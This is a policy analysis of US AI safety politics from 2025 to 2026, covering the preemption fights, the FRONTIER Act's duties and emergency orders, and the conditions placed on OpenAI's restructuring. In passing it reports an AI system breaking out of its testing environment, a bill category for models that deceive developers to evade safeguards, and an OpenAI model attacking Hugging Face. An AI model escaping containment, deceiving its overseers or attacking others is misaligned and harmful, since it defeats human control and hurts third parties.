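After the July vote, Bannon told Nguyen that he was not against AI but objected to "a completely unregulated AI driven by four people", and named Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Dario Amodei and David Sacks. He included Amodei even though Amodei's company, Anthropic, had also opposed the moratorium, according to Quartz. In Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion* (2026), Bannon speaks of "summoning the demon", but the fundamental question for him is whether the "tech bros" or the American people control the country.

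So a rule that made AI safer while leaving the same companies in charge might not satisfy him. He went into more detail in September 2026 at the Pro-Human Assembly, the Future of Life Institute's conference in Washington. Texas Public Radio reports that he wanted slower AI development, a national regulator and a complete separation of American AI from China. WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) reports that he told the audience, "We're not doomers", and demanded that American labs expel all Chinese nationals.

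Hawley said he opposed the defense-bill provision to protect children and let states govern themselves. Greene spoke mostly of states' rights, but also said that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years. In Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*, she also refuses to vote for "Skynet", the machine network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Davis was angry about copyright, harm to children and discrimination against conservatives.

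Republican state lawmakers are more moderate. Paxton wants Texas to regulate lightly, and would give Washington limited authority over national security and interstate commerce. Fiefia, in Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026), would leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states and have the federal government deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. That division is sensible, but the state laws that safety groups value most, SB-53 and the RAISE Act, deal with exactly the risks that Fiefia would hand to Washington. If Congress took over those risks and then wrote weak rules, safety groups could lose these laws even if the ones he favours survived. His own frontier bill suggests that he would not want this, and he opposes even a three-year federal freeze on state rules.

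### Objections to the alliance and the allies' replies

The most obvious complaint is about safety groups' choice of allies. At the assembly, Bannon spoke directly after Bernie Sanders, the socialist senator from Vermont. The World Socialist Web Site's *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026) attacked Sanders and the union leaders Liz Shuler and Randi Weingarten for sharing a platform with Bannon and Amy Kremer, an organiser of the January 6 rally. It described this as the start of an alliance with the "fascist right". This complaint resembles Elmore's charge that safety staff lend credibility to AI companies, except that here the advocates would be lending it to a political movement.

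Sanders's spokesperson said that Sanders and Bannon were not coordinating and did not want to appear together, according to Il Foglio's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon join forces against the “tech oligarchs”* (2026). The Future of Life Institute defended the gathering by appealing to common humanity. That March, it had published 33 principles for its "pro-human" movement, including that humans must stay in charge of AI.

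These answers work better for the moratorium than for the assembly. Someone who asks a senator to delete a clause isn't responsible for what other callers want, but an organiser who gives Bannon a stage helps him spread his whole programme, including his demand to expel Chinese researchers, which many people in the audience presumably rejected. That demand also gets in the way of an agreement with China to restrain AI, a goal that some safety advocates share with Sanders. It is hard to see how American scientists could help build trust with Chinese colleagues whom their government had just expelled.

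Other critics worry about losing access to the White House. Sacks and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had both backed the moratorium, so the groups that helped defeat it embarrassed officials they might need later. Leicht expressed a similar concern in October 2025 when calling for a truce with the tech right. By September 2026, Trump was dismissing the idea that AI could destroy humanity as a "HOAX", and the Defense Department was posting "Americanism, not effective altruism".

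It is hard to blame the alliance for much of this. Sacks had his own quarrel with safety advocates, and the insults of September 2026 followed an Anthropic researcher's public resignation and the companies' calls for a slowdown. Axios' *New push for national AI rules likely after state ban fails* (2025) reported that Trump's own aides were split over the moratorium, partly because some feared it would stop states from protecting children on social media. After the vote, the White House said that Trump fully supported the Senate's version of the bill.

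The alliance also brought leverage over Republican politicians, which Leicht had looked for without success in February 2025. But that leverage belonged to Bannon, the governors and the parents' groups, who could use it for their own demands. Safety groups could not count on having it again.

The objection that has held up best is that these partners can stop a law but have not shown that they can write one. Mowshowitz thinks that blocking a bill and passing one require different coalitions and different arguments. People can oppose a bad bill for different reasons without contradicting each other. He thinks advocates who want to pass a good one should explain what they really want it to do, though they can offer other politicians more reasons to support it. One reader drew the opposite lesson from July, that advocates should add things other groups care about to a bill until they have a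 majority. That might win more votes, but the frontier rules would be the easiest part to trade away.

The assembly showed how far apart the partners were. Sanders wanted an immediate pause, a permanent ban on superintelligence and a treaty with China, while Bannon wanted a slowdown and no exchange of technology with China. A law requiring safety tests would be consistent with both positions, but neither man had come to Washington to ask for one.

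ARI's Chris MacKenzie was more hopeful. He reminded Woolf that Congress had passed the Take It Down Act, a law against non-consensual deepfakes, with wide support from both parties in the first five months of 2025. The parties did cooperate, but agreement was easy because few politicians want to defend such deepfakes and Melania Trump had endorsed the bill. Fiefia's proposal is a harder test of cooperation because it would impose duties on the largest AI developers. He plans to reintroduce it in 2027.

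These alliances may soon face another test in Congress. Democrats won both houses in November 2026, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their new Senate majority at 56 to 44. If Republicans insist on the usual 60 votes to end debate, united Democrats will need four Republican votes to pass an AI law. The moratorium's opponents also needed four Republicans in July 2025, but only to delete a clause. This time Republicans such as Hawley would have to vote for the same text as Sanders, and Trump could still veto it.

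## Trading state laws for federal safety rules

The opponents of the 2025 moratorium could agree easily because Congress was offering them nothing in return. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed binding federal safety duties for frontier developers in exchange for preempting some state AI laws. Several safety groups rejected the plan, and one ran advertisements against it in Trahan's district. Seven weeks later the sponsors returned with a bill that some of the same groups praised. In November Trahan proposed letting stronger state laws stand.

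### The June draft

The two published the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June as a discussion draft, a text that sponsors circulate for comment before introducing a bill. Two more members from each party joined them. Much of the draft's 269 pages dealt with jobs, cybersecurity and research, but the first part would have regulated companies that had trained a frontier model and earned more than $500 million in annual revenue. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, expected these companies to include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI.

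The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office sets out what these companies would have had to do:

- Each company would publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, covering its risk thresholds, its tests, the security of its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and its decisions to use a model internally or release it.
- It would hire a private auditor licensed by CAISI. The auditor would check whether the company had followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough.
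- It would report a critical safety incident to CAISI within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone was at imminent risk of death or serious injury.
- It could not punish employees or contractors for lawfully reporting violations of federal AI law. A worker who suffered retaliation could get the job back, with double back pay.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The audits would have taken place every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

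Violations could cost up to $1 million a day, and state attorneys general could go to court alongside the federal government. A violation that lasted a year could cost $365 million, or 73% of revenue for a company just above the threshold. CAISI would have received $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, ten times its 2026 budget, and could have paid technical experts more than the normal civil service scale allows.

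*A view from DC*, a column from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, called this regime arguably stronger than the existing state ones, but noted that no federal agency could have vetoed a model's release.

In return, states would have lost for three years the power to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. They would have kept laws on how people use or deploy AI, laws that apply to everyone, and the right of injured people to sue under common law. Roll Call reports that Trahan's office expected the preempted laws to include California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of SB 942, the state's law on watermarking AI content. The office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but the draft did not distinguish this from preemption. SB 53 and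 the RAISE Act would have stopped applying, and federal duties modelled on them would have taken their place. Broadband Breakfast reported that those duties would also have expired after three years, so Congress would have had to renew the arrangement or let states regulate model development again.

### The campaign against Trahan

Opponents began campaigning before they could read the draft. In May, ARI, Encode, Public Citizen, Demand Progress and others started a petition asking Trahan not to cosponsor a bill to preempt state AI laws. In *Voters Warn Trahan*, MacKenzie reported more than 3,800 signatures from Massachusetts voters. The Tech Oversight Project (2026) warned in a letter that month that preemption could threaten the state's law against deepfake revenge porn, along with child-safety laws elsewhere.

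ARI announced its advertisements on 1 June, three days before the draft came out. They asked viewers to call Rep. Trahan and sign the petition, according to MacKenzie's *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption*. MASSterList's *Keller on states' rights and a bizarre AI battle* describes one advertisement in which "Amazing Grace" plays over headlines about a chatbot that a mother blamed for her son's suicide and another that may have advised a school gunman. The column contrasts this with a calmer Boston Globe article by ARI's president, Brad Carson, who acknowledged that the draft "does not ban every state AI law".

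The Tech Oversight Project also released a survey of Trahan's district that day. According to its *TOP-PPP POLL* (2026), wide majorities opposed her efforts to weaken laws on chatbots and catastrophic risk. Campaigners had paid for the survey, and the voters could not have seen the text, so the results are weak evidence of how they would have judged the actual trade.

If the sponsors read their own draft correctly, the advertisements were misleading. On that reading, a state could still have regulated chatbots that talk to children, because that is a matter of deployment, not development. Opponents doubted that courts would keep the two separate. A company that must stop its chatbot from encouraging suicide may have to change how it trains the model, and could then claim that the state was regulating development. In mid-June, 203 legislators from 42 states, including Doug Fiefia of Utah,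 wrote to Congress opposing the draft. *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026), from State Sen. Michael Moore's office, says Moore led the effort with Blessing, an Ohio Republican, and with ARI's help. The legislators predicted in the letter, quoted by Broadband Breakfast, that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize" the clause in court. Moore and Blessing (2026) also pointed to the history of social media, where they thought companies had written their own rules.

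Carson's main objection would have applied however well the draft was written. He told Roll Call that it turned the current floor of state laws into a federal ceiling, so states could not respond to new dangers while Congress stalled. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for working across party lines and for addressing catastrophic risk and loss of control, but said that a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts".

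On 18 June more than 130 groups asked congressional leaders to reject the draft. Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026) lists the service workers' union SEIU, Common Cause and the Center for Biological Diversity among them. Most of these groups have little to do with frontier AI, and a better safety framework would not have made up for their loss of state laws.

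Politicians also objected. Hendrix reports that the co-chairs of a House commission on AI, including the Democrat Ted Lieu, said the draft could not serve "as the basis for productive dialogue". The Texas Republican Chip Roy called preemption a "non-starter" in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The White House liked preemption but, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), had been sceptical of any approach that imposed strict requirements on companies. The draft would therefore have struggled to pass even if every safety group had backed it.

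Its clearest supporters were two technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council. A third, TechNet, later called it "a constructive starting point". Trahan kept negotiating. On 9 June she told reporters that something needed to happen that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026).

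### The FRONTIER Act

As a single bill, the draft might have had to go through eight House committees. Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the sponsors split it up and that the frontier safety rules went to the Energy and Commerce Committee as a separate bill. The same six members introduced it on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. One of them, Erin Houchin, said that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

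The bill gives larger developers more duties, according to the July *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must publish a report on each new model it deploys and tell the government about critical safety incidents. These include a loss of control over a model and, in some circumstances, a model deceiving its developer to get around safeguards. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in the past three years, must also publish a risk framework, register with the government and undergo an annual audit. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, must also keep an independent assessor who judges whether its safeguards are adequate.

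The biggest addition lets the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the secretary finds that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts up to 90, and the secretary needs a new finding to renew it. The company can demand a quick hearing, where the secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court. Disobeying an order can cost $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully is a crime.

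The bill also narrows preemption to three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. States keep their laws on children, on the use of AI and on what their own agencies buy. California's training-data law would probably survive, because it does not obviously fall under any of the three. But Trahan's office names SB-53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB-315 as the kind of law the clause is meant to displace. The sponsors had made concessions mainly to the safety groups' allies.

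Many safety specialists were enthusiastic anyway. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Rep. Lori Trahan's office published the comment in *What They're Saying*, a collection of praise from nine organisations. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had backed the petition in May, said that the sponsors deserved credit for taking criticism seriously but that important issues remained. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, King of the Foundation for American Innovation praised the bill for leaving detailed technical standards to the assessors, who can change them as models improve.

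The consumer group Public Knowledge reversed its position. It had opposed the June draft because it considered the preemption clause too broad, but had offered to work with the sponsors. After they narrowed the clause, it called the bill "the best proposal (so far)", according to the *ICYMI* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) remained critical. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson welcomed the power to halt a release but warned that the bill would preempt state laws immediately, while a market of federally licensed assessors would take years to develop. Preemption no longer had an end date. He also objected to the bill's test of adequate safety, which is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, because the developer would make that calculation first. A company that expects its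 model to cure diseases could use that benefit to justify a great deal of risk. An outside assessor would check the biggest companies' calculations, but the release would go ahead unless the secretary intervened.

### Trahan's move to a floor

On 19 November, Trahan released a new summary that changed the clause on state laws to floor preemption, which would keep any state law more protective than the federal act. Broadband Breakfast reported ten days later that the full text was still not public. In September Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a House vote in December, but by the end of November the bill had still not received a vote. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in January, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a House that Democrats control.

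A floor is hard to apply when the state and federal laws are each stricter in different ways. A state might require incident reports within 24 hours but no audits, while the federal law allows 72 hours and requires audits. Someone would have to decide whether to compare the two laws as a whole or one duty at a time, and Broadband Breakfast lists who would decide as an open question. If the laws were compared as a whole, SB-53 could be judged weaker than a federal act with outside assessors and emergency orders. The floor would be most useful for future state laws.

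A floor also takes away much of what industry was to gain. In July, Obernolte's office promised a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules, but under a floor a company would still have to follow the strictest state's law. Keith reports that Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association told a panel in December that "the real question" was whether the country had a harmonised national approach. On the same panel, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections, which could bring uniformity without lowering anyone's standards but would cost companies more than the July bill.

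### Leicht's criticism and the bet on waiting

Anton Leicht, who had urged a truce with the tech right in 2025, liked the June draft and thought safety groups had treated it badly. In *The Flood*, written the month after the draft came out, he says the groups faced a hard choice because both the safety gains and the political downsides of preemption were real. He thinks they acted in public as though there were nothing to weigh, and he complains that ARI's advertisements didn't mention the draft's safety merits.

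Leicht attributes the rejection to two decisions. First, the groups wanted to defeat early deals quickly because they believed state campaigns and growing public interest in AI would keep improving the terms. Second, they had committed to the broad alliance of 2025, most of whose members would never accept preemption in return for narrow rules on frontier AI. Leicht considers each decision reasonable on its own. But he worries that a politician who cares about safety and disagrees with the alliance about privacy or copyright might see how Trahan was treated and keep quiet.

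Comparing the June draft with the July bill partly tests the first decision. The table makes this comparison for someone whose main concern is catastrophe. The 72-hour deadline comes from *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary on the bill.

| Clause | June draft | July bill | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that need a risk framework | Over $500 million in revenue | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Mixed |
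| Content of the framework | Topics listed in the draft | Must also meet federal minimum requirements | Stronger |
| Compliance audits | Every six months | Every year | Weaker |
| Outside check on whether safeguards are adequate | All large developers | Very large developers only | Narrower |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours in emergencies | 72 hours | Mostly stronger |
| Power to stop a model | None | Emergency orders | Much stronger |
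| Highest civil penalty | $1 million a day | $10 million a day for defying an order | Stronger |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Reinstatement and double back pay | No such section | Weaker |
| Money for the federal overseer | $100 million a year | No comparable sum | Weaker |
| State laws displaced | Any that target model development | Those on three catastrophic-risk subjects | Narrower |
| End of preemption | After three years | None | Worse |

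The July bill is better on balance, mainly because it would let the government stop a dangerous model. But using that power would take staff who understand the model, because the secretary must make a written finding and defend it at a hearing. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another commentary, expected the new office to be "unprepared, underpowered", without the resources that CAISI would have had under the June draft. It added that the office could raise the computing threshold for coverage but not lower it, so a dangerous model trained with less computing power could fall outside the law.

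The July bill was in one way worse for safety groups than the June draft, because it would have preempted SB-53 and the RAISE Act permanently instead of for three years. The November floor fixed this and is the change that most clearly favours the people who waited. No other clause of the November summary is known to have changed, so the gaps on whistleblowers and money may remain.

The November election cannot have caused any of the July improvements. The sponsors had asked for comments in June and would probably have changed something anyway. Public Knowledge's reversal is good evidence that criticism narrowed the preemption clause, since the sponsors fixed what the group had complained about. It is weaker evidence that the advertisements had an effect, because Public Knowledge had combined its opposition with an offer to help. The OpenAI incident may have made the emergency powers easier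 to defend, but it came too late to explain much of their drafting. Daniel Parshall of the Canary Institute for AI Policy, whom Trahan's office quoted, thought the revision showed seven weeks of actual work.

By contrast, Trahan did not replace the ceiling on frontier safety laws with a floor until 16 days after Democrats won both houses. Carson had made the complaint about floors and ceilings in June, but the July text still kept the ceiling after weeks of advertisements, petitions and letters. Further AI incidents and continued lobbying may have contributed to the change, but the election is the likeliest reason for its timing, because Trahan would soon need fewer Republican votes. Opponents of the June draft could hope for a Democratic win but could not count on it. If Republicans had kept the House, the July text might well have been the best offer available.

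Safety groups probably lost little by refusing the draft, since Leicht himself concedes that "in all likelihood, that bill was never going to pass anyway". If he is right, they gave up a small chance of federal duties in 2026 and kept the state laws in the meantime. His point about frightened politicians is harder to test. All six members who released the draft also sponsored the July bill, so the campaign did not drive any of them away. But LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed only those six in early September. Others may have been afraid to join, or they may simply have been busy with an election. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) described her troubles as a preview of what awaited other liberal Democrats who worked with Republicans on technology.

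Leicht was also too pessimistic about the alliance. Public Knowledge accepted preemption of frontier safety laws once its own concerns were addressed, and Leicht himself called the revised bill "actually worth going for". A looser coalition, in which each group bargains over the clauses it knows best, may reach deals that the 130 signatories could not reach together.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) complained in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no law or proposal required a developer's safety practices to adequately address the risks. The July bill comes close to meeting that standard for the largest companies, because assessors must judge whether their practices are adequate, but it still leaves release decisions to the companies.

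Better terms are also worth less if they make a law less likely. Waiting for a floor that makes the bill 50% more valuable was a mistake if the chance of passage fell by more than a third. The chance was already low in June, and the new Congress may well raise it. But the bill will probably still need Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's signature, and the floor gives Republicans less reason to agree.

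## Legal challenges to OpenAI's restructuring

Opponents of OpenAI's restructuring tried to enforce a duty the company already had, whereas the FRONTIER Act would create new duties for AI companies. OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation, and a nonprofit's directors must by law pursue its stated purpose. OpenAI's purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people.

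In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would take its business out of the nonprofit's control. Opponents argued that this would violate charity law, which courts and state attorneys general can enforce whatever the White House's AI policy. The proposed federal ban on state AI laws probably would not have affected charity law, which applies to all charities and doesn't mention AI.

### What OpenAI wanted to change

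OpenAI relied on donations until 2019, when it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money from investors. The nonprofit's board managed the subsidiary, whose operating agreement put the mission ahead of profit. Investors could earn only up to a cap, and the nonprofit owned any profit above it.

Under the December 2024 plan, the subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose stated aims include a public benefit. It would run the business, and the nonprofit would own shares in it and pay for charitable work in health care, education and science.

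OpenAI said it needed to restructure to compete. Its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025) cited Google's $75 billion commitment to AI and Meta's plan to spend up to $65 billion that year. It also said that many potential investors had turned OpenAI down because of its unusual structure, and that those who did invest had insisted on changing it. Fortune reported that OpenAI had to finish restructuring by the end of 2025 to receive all of a $40 billion funding round led by SoftBank. Anyone who could delay the restructuring therefore had bargaining power.

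### Who can enforce a charity's purpose

A charity has no shareholders to sue directors who mismanage it, and its beneficiaries may be too numerous to sue for themselves, so the state attorney general is mainly responsible for doing so. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there. In OpenAI's case they are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also had authority because California law extends to out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets there.

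An attorney general can demand documents and explanations, and can ask a court to stop a transaction that would violate the charity's purpose. Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. The Markup (2025) reported that by January 2025 Bonta was asking OpenAI how it planned to move assets out of the nonprofit. Both attorneys general had started their inquiries before most opponents wrote to them.

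Private individuals have much less power. A charity's own directors can sue, and a donor who claims to have given money in trust for a particular purpose can try to. California's attorney general can also let a private person sue on the state's behalf, as a "relator". Elon Musk asked for this status, and Bonta's office refused in April 2025.

People outside a lawsuit can ask to file a friend-of-the-court (amicus) brief, which can give the judge facts and arguments that the two sides have left out. Filing one does not make them parties to the case, so they can't add claims, demand documents, question witnesses or appeal. The judge can also reject the brief, or accept it and ignore it.

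### Musk's lawsuit and two briefs

Musk helped found OpenAI, gave it $38 million and left its board in 2018. He sued in 2024, a year after starting a rival company, xAI. He accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of "stealing a charity". His claims included breach of charitable trust, meaning that they had misused assets intended for a charitable purpose, and unjust enrichment, meaning that they had unfairly profited. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, was also a defendant.

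Musk was an awkward advocate for nonprofit control, given his own earlier proposal. In early 2018 he had proposed taking charge of OpenAI himself, either through a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or by merging it into Tesla, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026).

Some safety advocates played a minor part in this case, though they did not start it. In December 2024 Encode asked to file a brief supporting Musk's request to freeze the restructuring until trial. Encode argued that the public had its own interest in keeping such powerful technology under a charity legally bound to put safety first. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused the freeze in March 2025 and offered an early trial instead.

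Twelve former OpenAI employees followed with a brief in April, when OpenAI was trying to get the case dismissed. Having worked there, they could say more credibly than Musk, a competitor, that the company had presented nonprofit control as its reason for existing. They called that control a "fundamental safeguard" and critical to attracting staff. A month later, OpenAI's lawyers quoted those words approvingly to Bonta as proof that the 2019 structure had protected the mission.

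### Two appeals to the attorneys general

Safety advocates led the campaign that made the most developed legal argument. On 17 April 2025 Page Hedley, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, wrote to Jennings and Bonta with Nathan Calvin and Sunny Gandhi of Encode and Tyler Whitmer of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The signatories of their letter, Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), included law professors, ten former OpenAI employees and the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton, Joseph Stiglitz and Oliver Hart. Five of the former employees had also signed the brief in Musk's case.

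They argued that building AGI was only a means to OpenAI's purpose, which was to make AGI go well for everyone. They said the nonprofit could not sell its control even at a fair price, because no amount of money could buy the same influence over the technology. They compared the sale to a charity for safe nuclear development selling its control of the Manhattan Project to a company in 1943 to fund other good works. They also cited a 1991 Delaware ruling that people who run a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance that purpose.

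OpenAI answered that it could not influence AGI at all if it fell behind. The letter replied that this assumes humanity is better off if OpenAI gets there first. It questioned that assumption because the company had reportedly rushed safety tests and broken a promise to give 20% of its computing power to a safety team. It also argued that OpenAI differed from its rivals mainly in the nonprofit control it now wanted to drop. If the worry was that China might win, the letter added, OpenAI could help another American company. OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles, already promised that it would stop competing with and assist a careful, like-minded project that came close to AGI first.

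The argument about purpose is strong, but the argument about competition is weaker because control of a company that has run out of money is worth little. A judge might have left that choice to OpenAI's directors, so the campaign depended on attorneys general willing to press the point before a deal closed.

Eight days before the letter, a group of California nonprofits, foundations and labour leaders had petitioned Bonta separately. Safety advocates did not lead this group, which later called itself EyesOnOpenAI. Its members compared OpenAI to nonprofit health providers that became for-profit companies in the 1990s. They wanted Bonta to block the restructuring, properly value the charity's assets and transfer them to charities fully independent of OpenAI. The transfer could have created a very rich foundation without making any AI model safer.

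That August, the two campaigns worked with The Midas Project, a small group that monitors AI companies, on a letter asking OpenAI to be more open about the restructuring. More than 100 people and organisations signed it (Encode, 2025).

### The new plan of May 2025

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI dropped the most disputed part of its plan. The subsidiary would still become a public benefit corporation, but the nonprofit would control it. Chairman Bret Taylor wrote in the announcement (OpenAI, 2025) that the board made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. Jennings's office also credited "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. Neither statement mentioned Musk's lawsuit.

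Ten days later, OpenAI's lawyers replied to the California nonprofits that nobody was converting OpenAI's nonprofit into a for-profit company. They wrote that in 2019 it had received fair value, set by an independent valuation, for the assets it transferred to its subsidiary. They compared the arrangement to the Mozilla Foundation, a nonprofit that controls the company behind the Firefox browser. They also complained that the petitioners wanted to stop a restructuring OpenAI was not contemplating, which was true by then only because OpenAI had changed its plan after the petition.

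Hedley, Whitmer and their colleagues were not satisfied either. In a second letter from Not For Private Gain (2025), they explained why "control" of a public benefit corporation might mean very little. Unless its founding document says otherwise, the directors of such a company must balance the public benefit against shareholders' financial interests. They have the same duty whether the nonprofit or investors appoint them. If the nonprofit fires directors for choosing profit, their replacements may feel bound to make the same choice. Only significant shareholders can sue over a neglected public benefit, and the group knew of no reported case of any doing so.

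They asked the attorneys general to make OpenAI write the priority of its mission into the new company's certificate of incorporation. They also wanted the nonprofit to have enough power to enforce this priority, or for it to be enforced independently in some other way.

### The conditions of October 2025

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. It called this a recapitalisation because it replaced the capped-profit interests with ordinary shares. The nonprofit received about 26% of the new company. Microsoft received 27%, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft also keeps its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until someone verifies that OpenAI has reached AGI, whichever comes first.

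Jennings and Bonta agreed not to object, on conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is the fuller public text. Its most important terms for safety are:

- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit. It can order precautions, or stop the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
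- The committee's chair, at first the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not be a director of the company but can attend all its board meetings.
- Only the nonprofit can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them.
- The nonprofit must give Bonta's office 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the company's mission or control.
- Senior executives must be available to meet his office every quarter, and a San Francisco court settles disputes over the agreement.

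Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Hedley, Whitmer, Calvin and Vivian Dong, compares the outcome with what OpenAI had before and what it first proposed. The table gives the main points.

| | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit control | Manages the business | None | Approves safety decisions, appoints directors |
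| Attorneys general can protect the mission | Yes | No | Through the nonprofit's remaining powers and the agreed conditions |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Promise to stop competing and assist | Yes | Not by default | Yes, as part of the Charter |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, and all profits above the cap | Reportedly 9–19% | 26%, and a right to more shares if their value rises tenfold |

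They thought the restructuring still ran against OpenAI's mission but was "a substantial improvement" on the original proposal.

In a letter of 15 May, OpenAI's lawyers promised that the nonprofit could appoint and remove directors, but they still described those directors as balancing the mission against the interests of shareholders and others. The October terms barred the directors from doing this on safety matters. Hedley and his colleagues had asked for such a rule in May, although they wanted it to cover every decision. This is good evidence that outside pressure improved the terms after the headline concession, but it doesn't show how much their letters contributed, since lawyers for two attorneys general could have spotted the same weakness.

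### Whether the conditions bind

These conditions give safety stronger legal protection at OpenAI than a voluntary policy would. The company can drop its own policy when a competitor pulls ahead, but it needs the attorney general's written consent to end its agreement with California. The committee can also stop a release, which CAISI cannot do.

It is unclear whether the nonprofit would ever use its control over the company. When OpenAI restructured, every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, and the conditions require only one more separate director within a year. The same people therefore have to put the mission first as nonprofit directors and weigh investors' interests as company directors. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never been known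 to impose its values on the business. The nonprofit's board did try something similar in November 2023, when it removed Altman, but he returned within days after nearly all the staff backed him. That episode supports Weissman's conclusion more than his reason for it, because the board acted with full legal control and still could not enforce its decision.

Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If votes are proportional to ownership, removing a director against the nonprofit's wishes would require about nine-tenths of the remaining shares, so the other shareholders could not do it without Microsoft. The threat is small for now, but it would grow if the company issued new shares that reduced the nonprofit's portion.

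OpenAI has not published the September 2024 document that sets out the committee's powers in detail. The committee's members are part-time directors who oversee a company with thousands of employees, so Hedley and his colleagues wanted the committee to have full-time staff and outside experts. They also noticed that it has a financial incentive not to delay new models. The nonprofit gets extra shares only if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, so repeated delays could cost the nonprofit a great deal of money.

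The mission's priority also applies only to safety and security decisions. It does not obviously cover lobbying against regulation, and it cannot cover political spending by OpenAI's leaders as individuals.

Enforcement then falls to the attorneys general, who have no veto. They receive notice of certain changes but would have to persuade a judge to block them. California can at least hire experts to review those changes at the nonprofit's expense. But an attorney general has other interests to protect. The California agreement includes several lines about jobs, tax revenue and OpenAI's plans to expand in the state, and a promise to keep its headquarters there. An official who had just secured that promise may hesitate to sue the company over a model release.

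The conditions did not prevent OpenAI's model from attacking Hugging Face in July 2026, less than nine months after they took effect. A committee that reviews releases can easily miss a failure during testing, so the attack doesn't prove that the conditions are useless. A better test would be whether the committee delays a profitable model against the wishes of OpenAI's executives. The attorneys general could learn a lot by asking for the committee's written reasons each time it approves a major release, as Hedley and his colleagues suggested.

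### The trial of 2026

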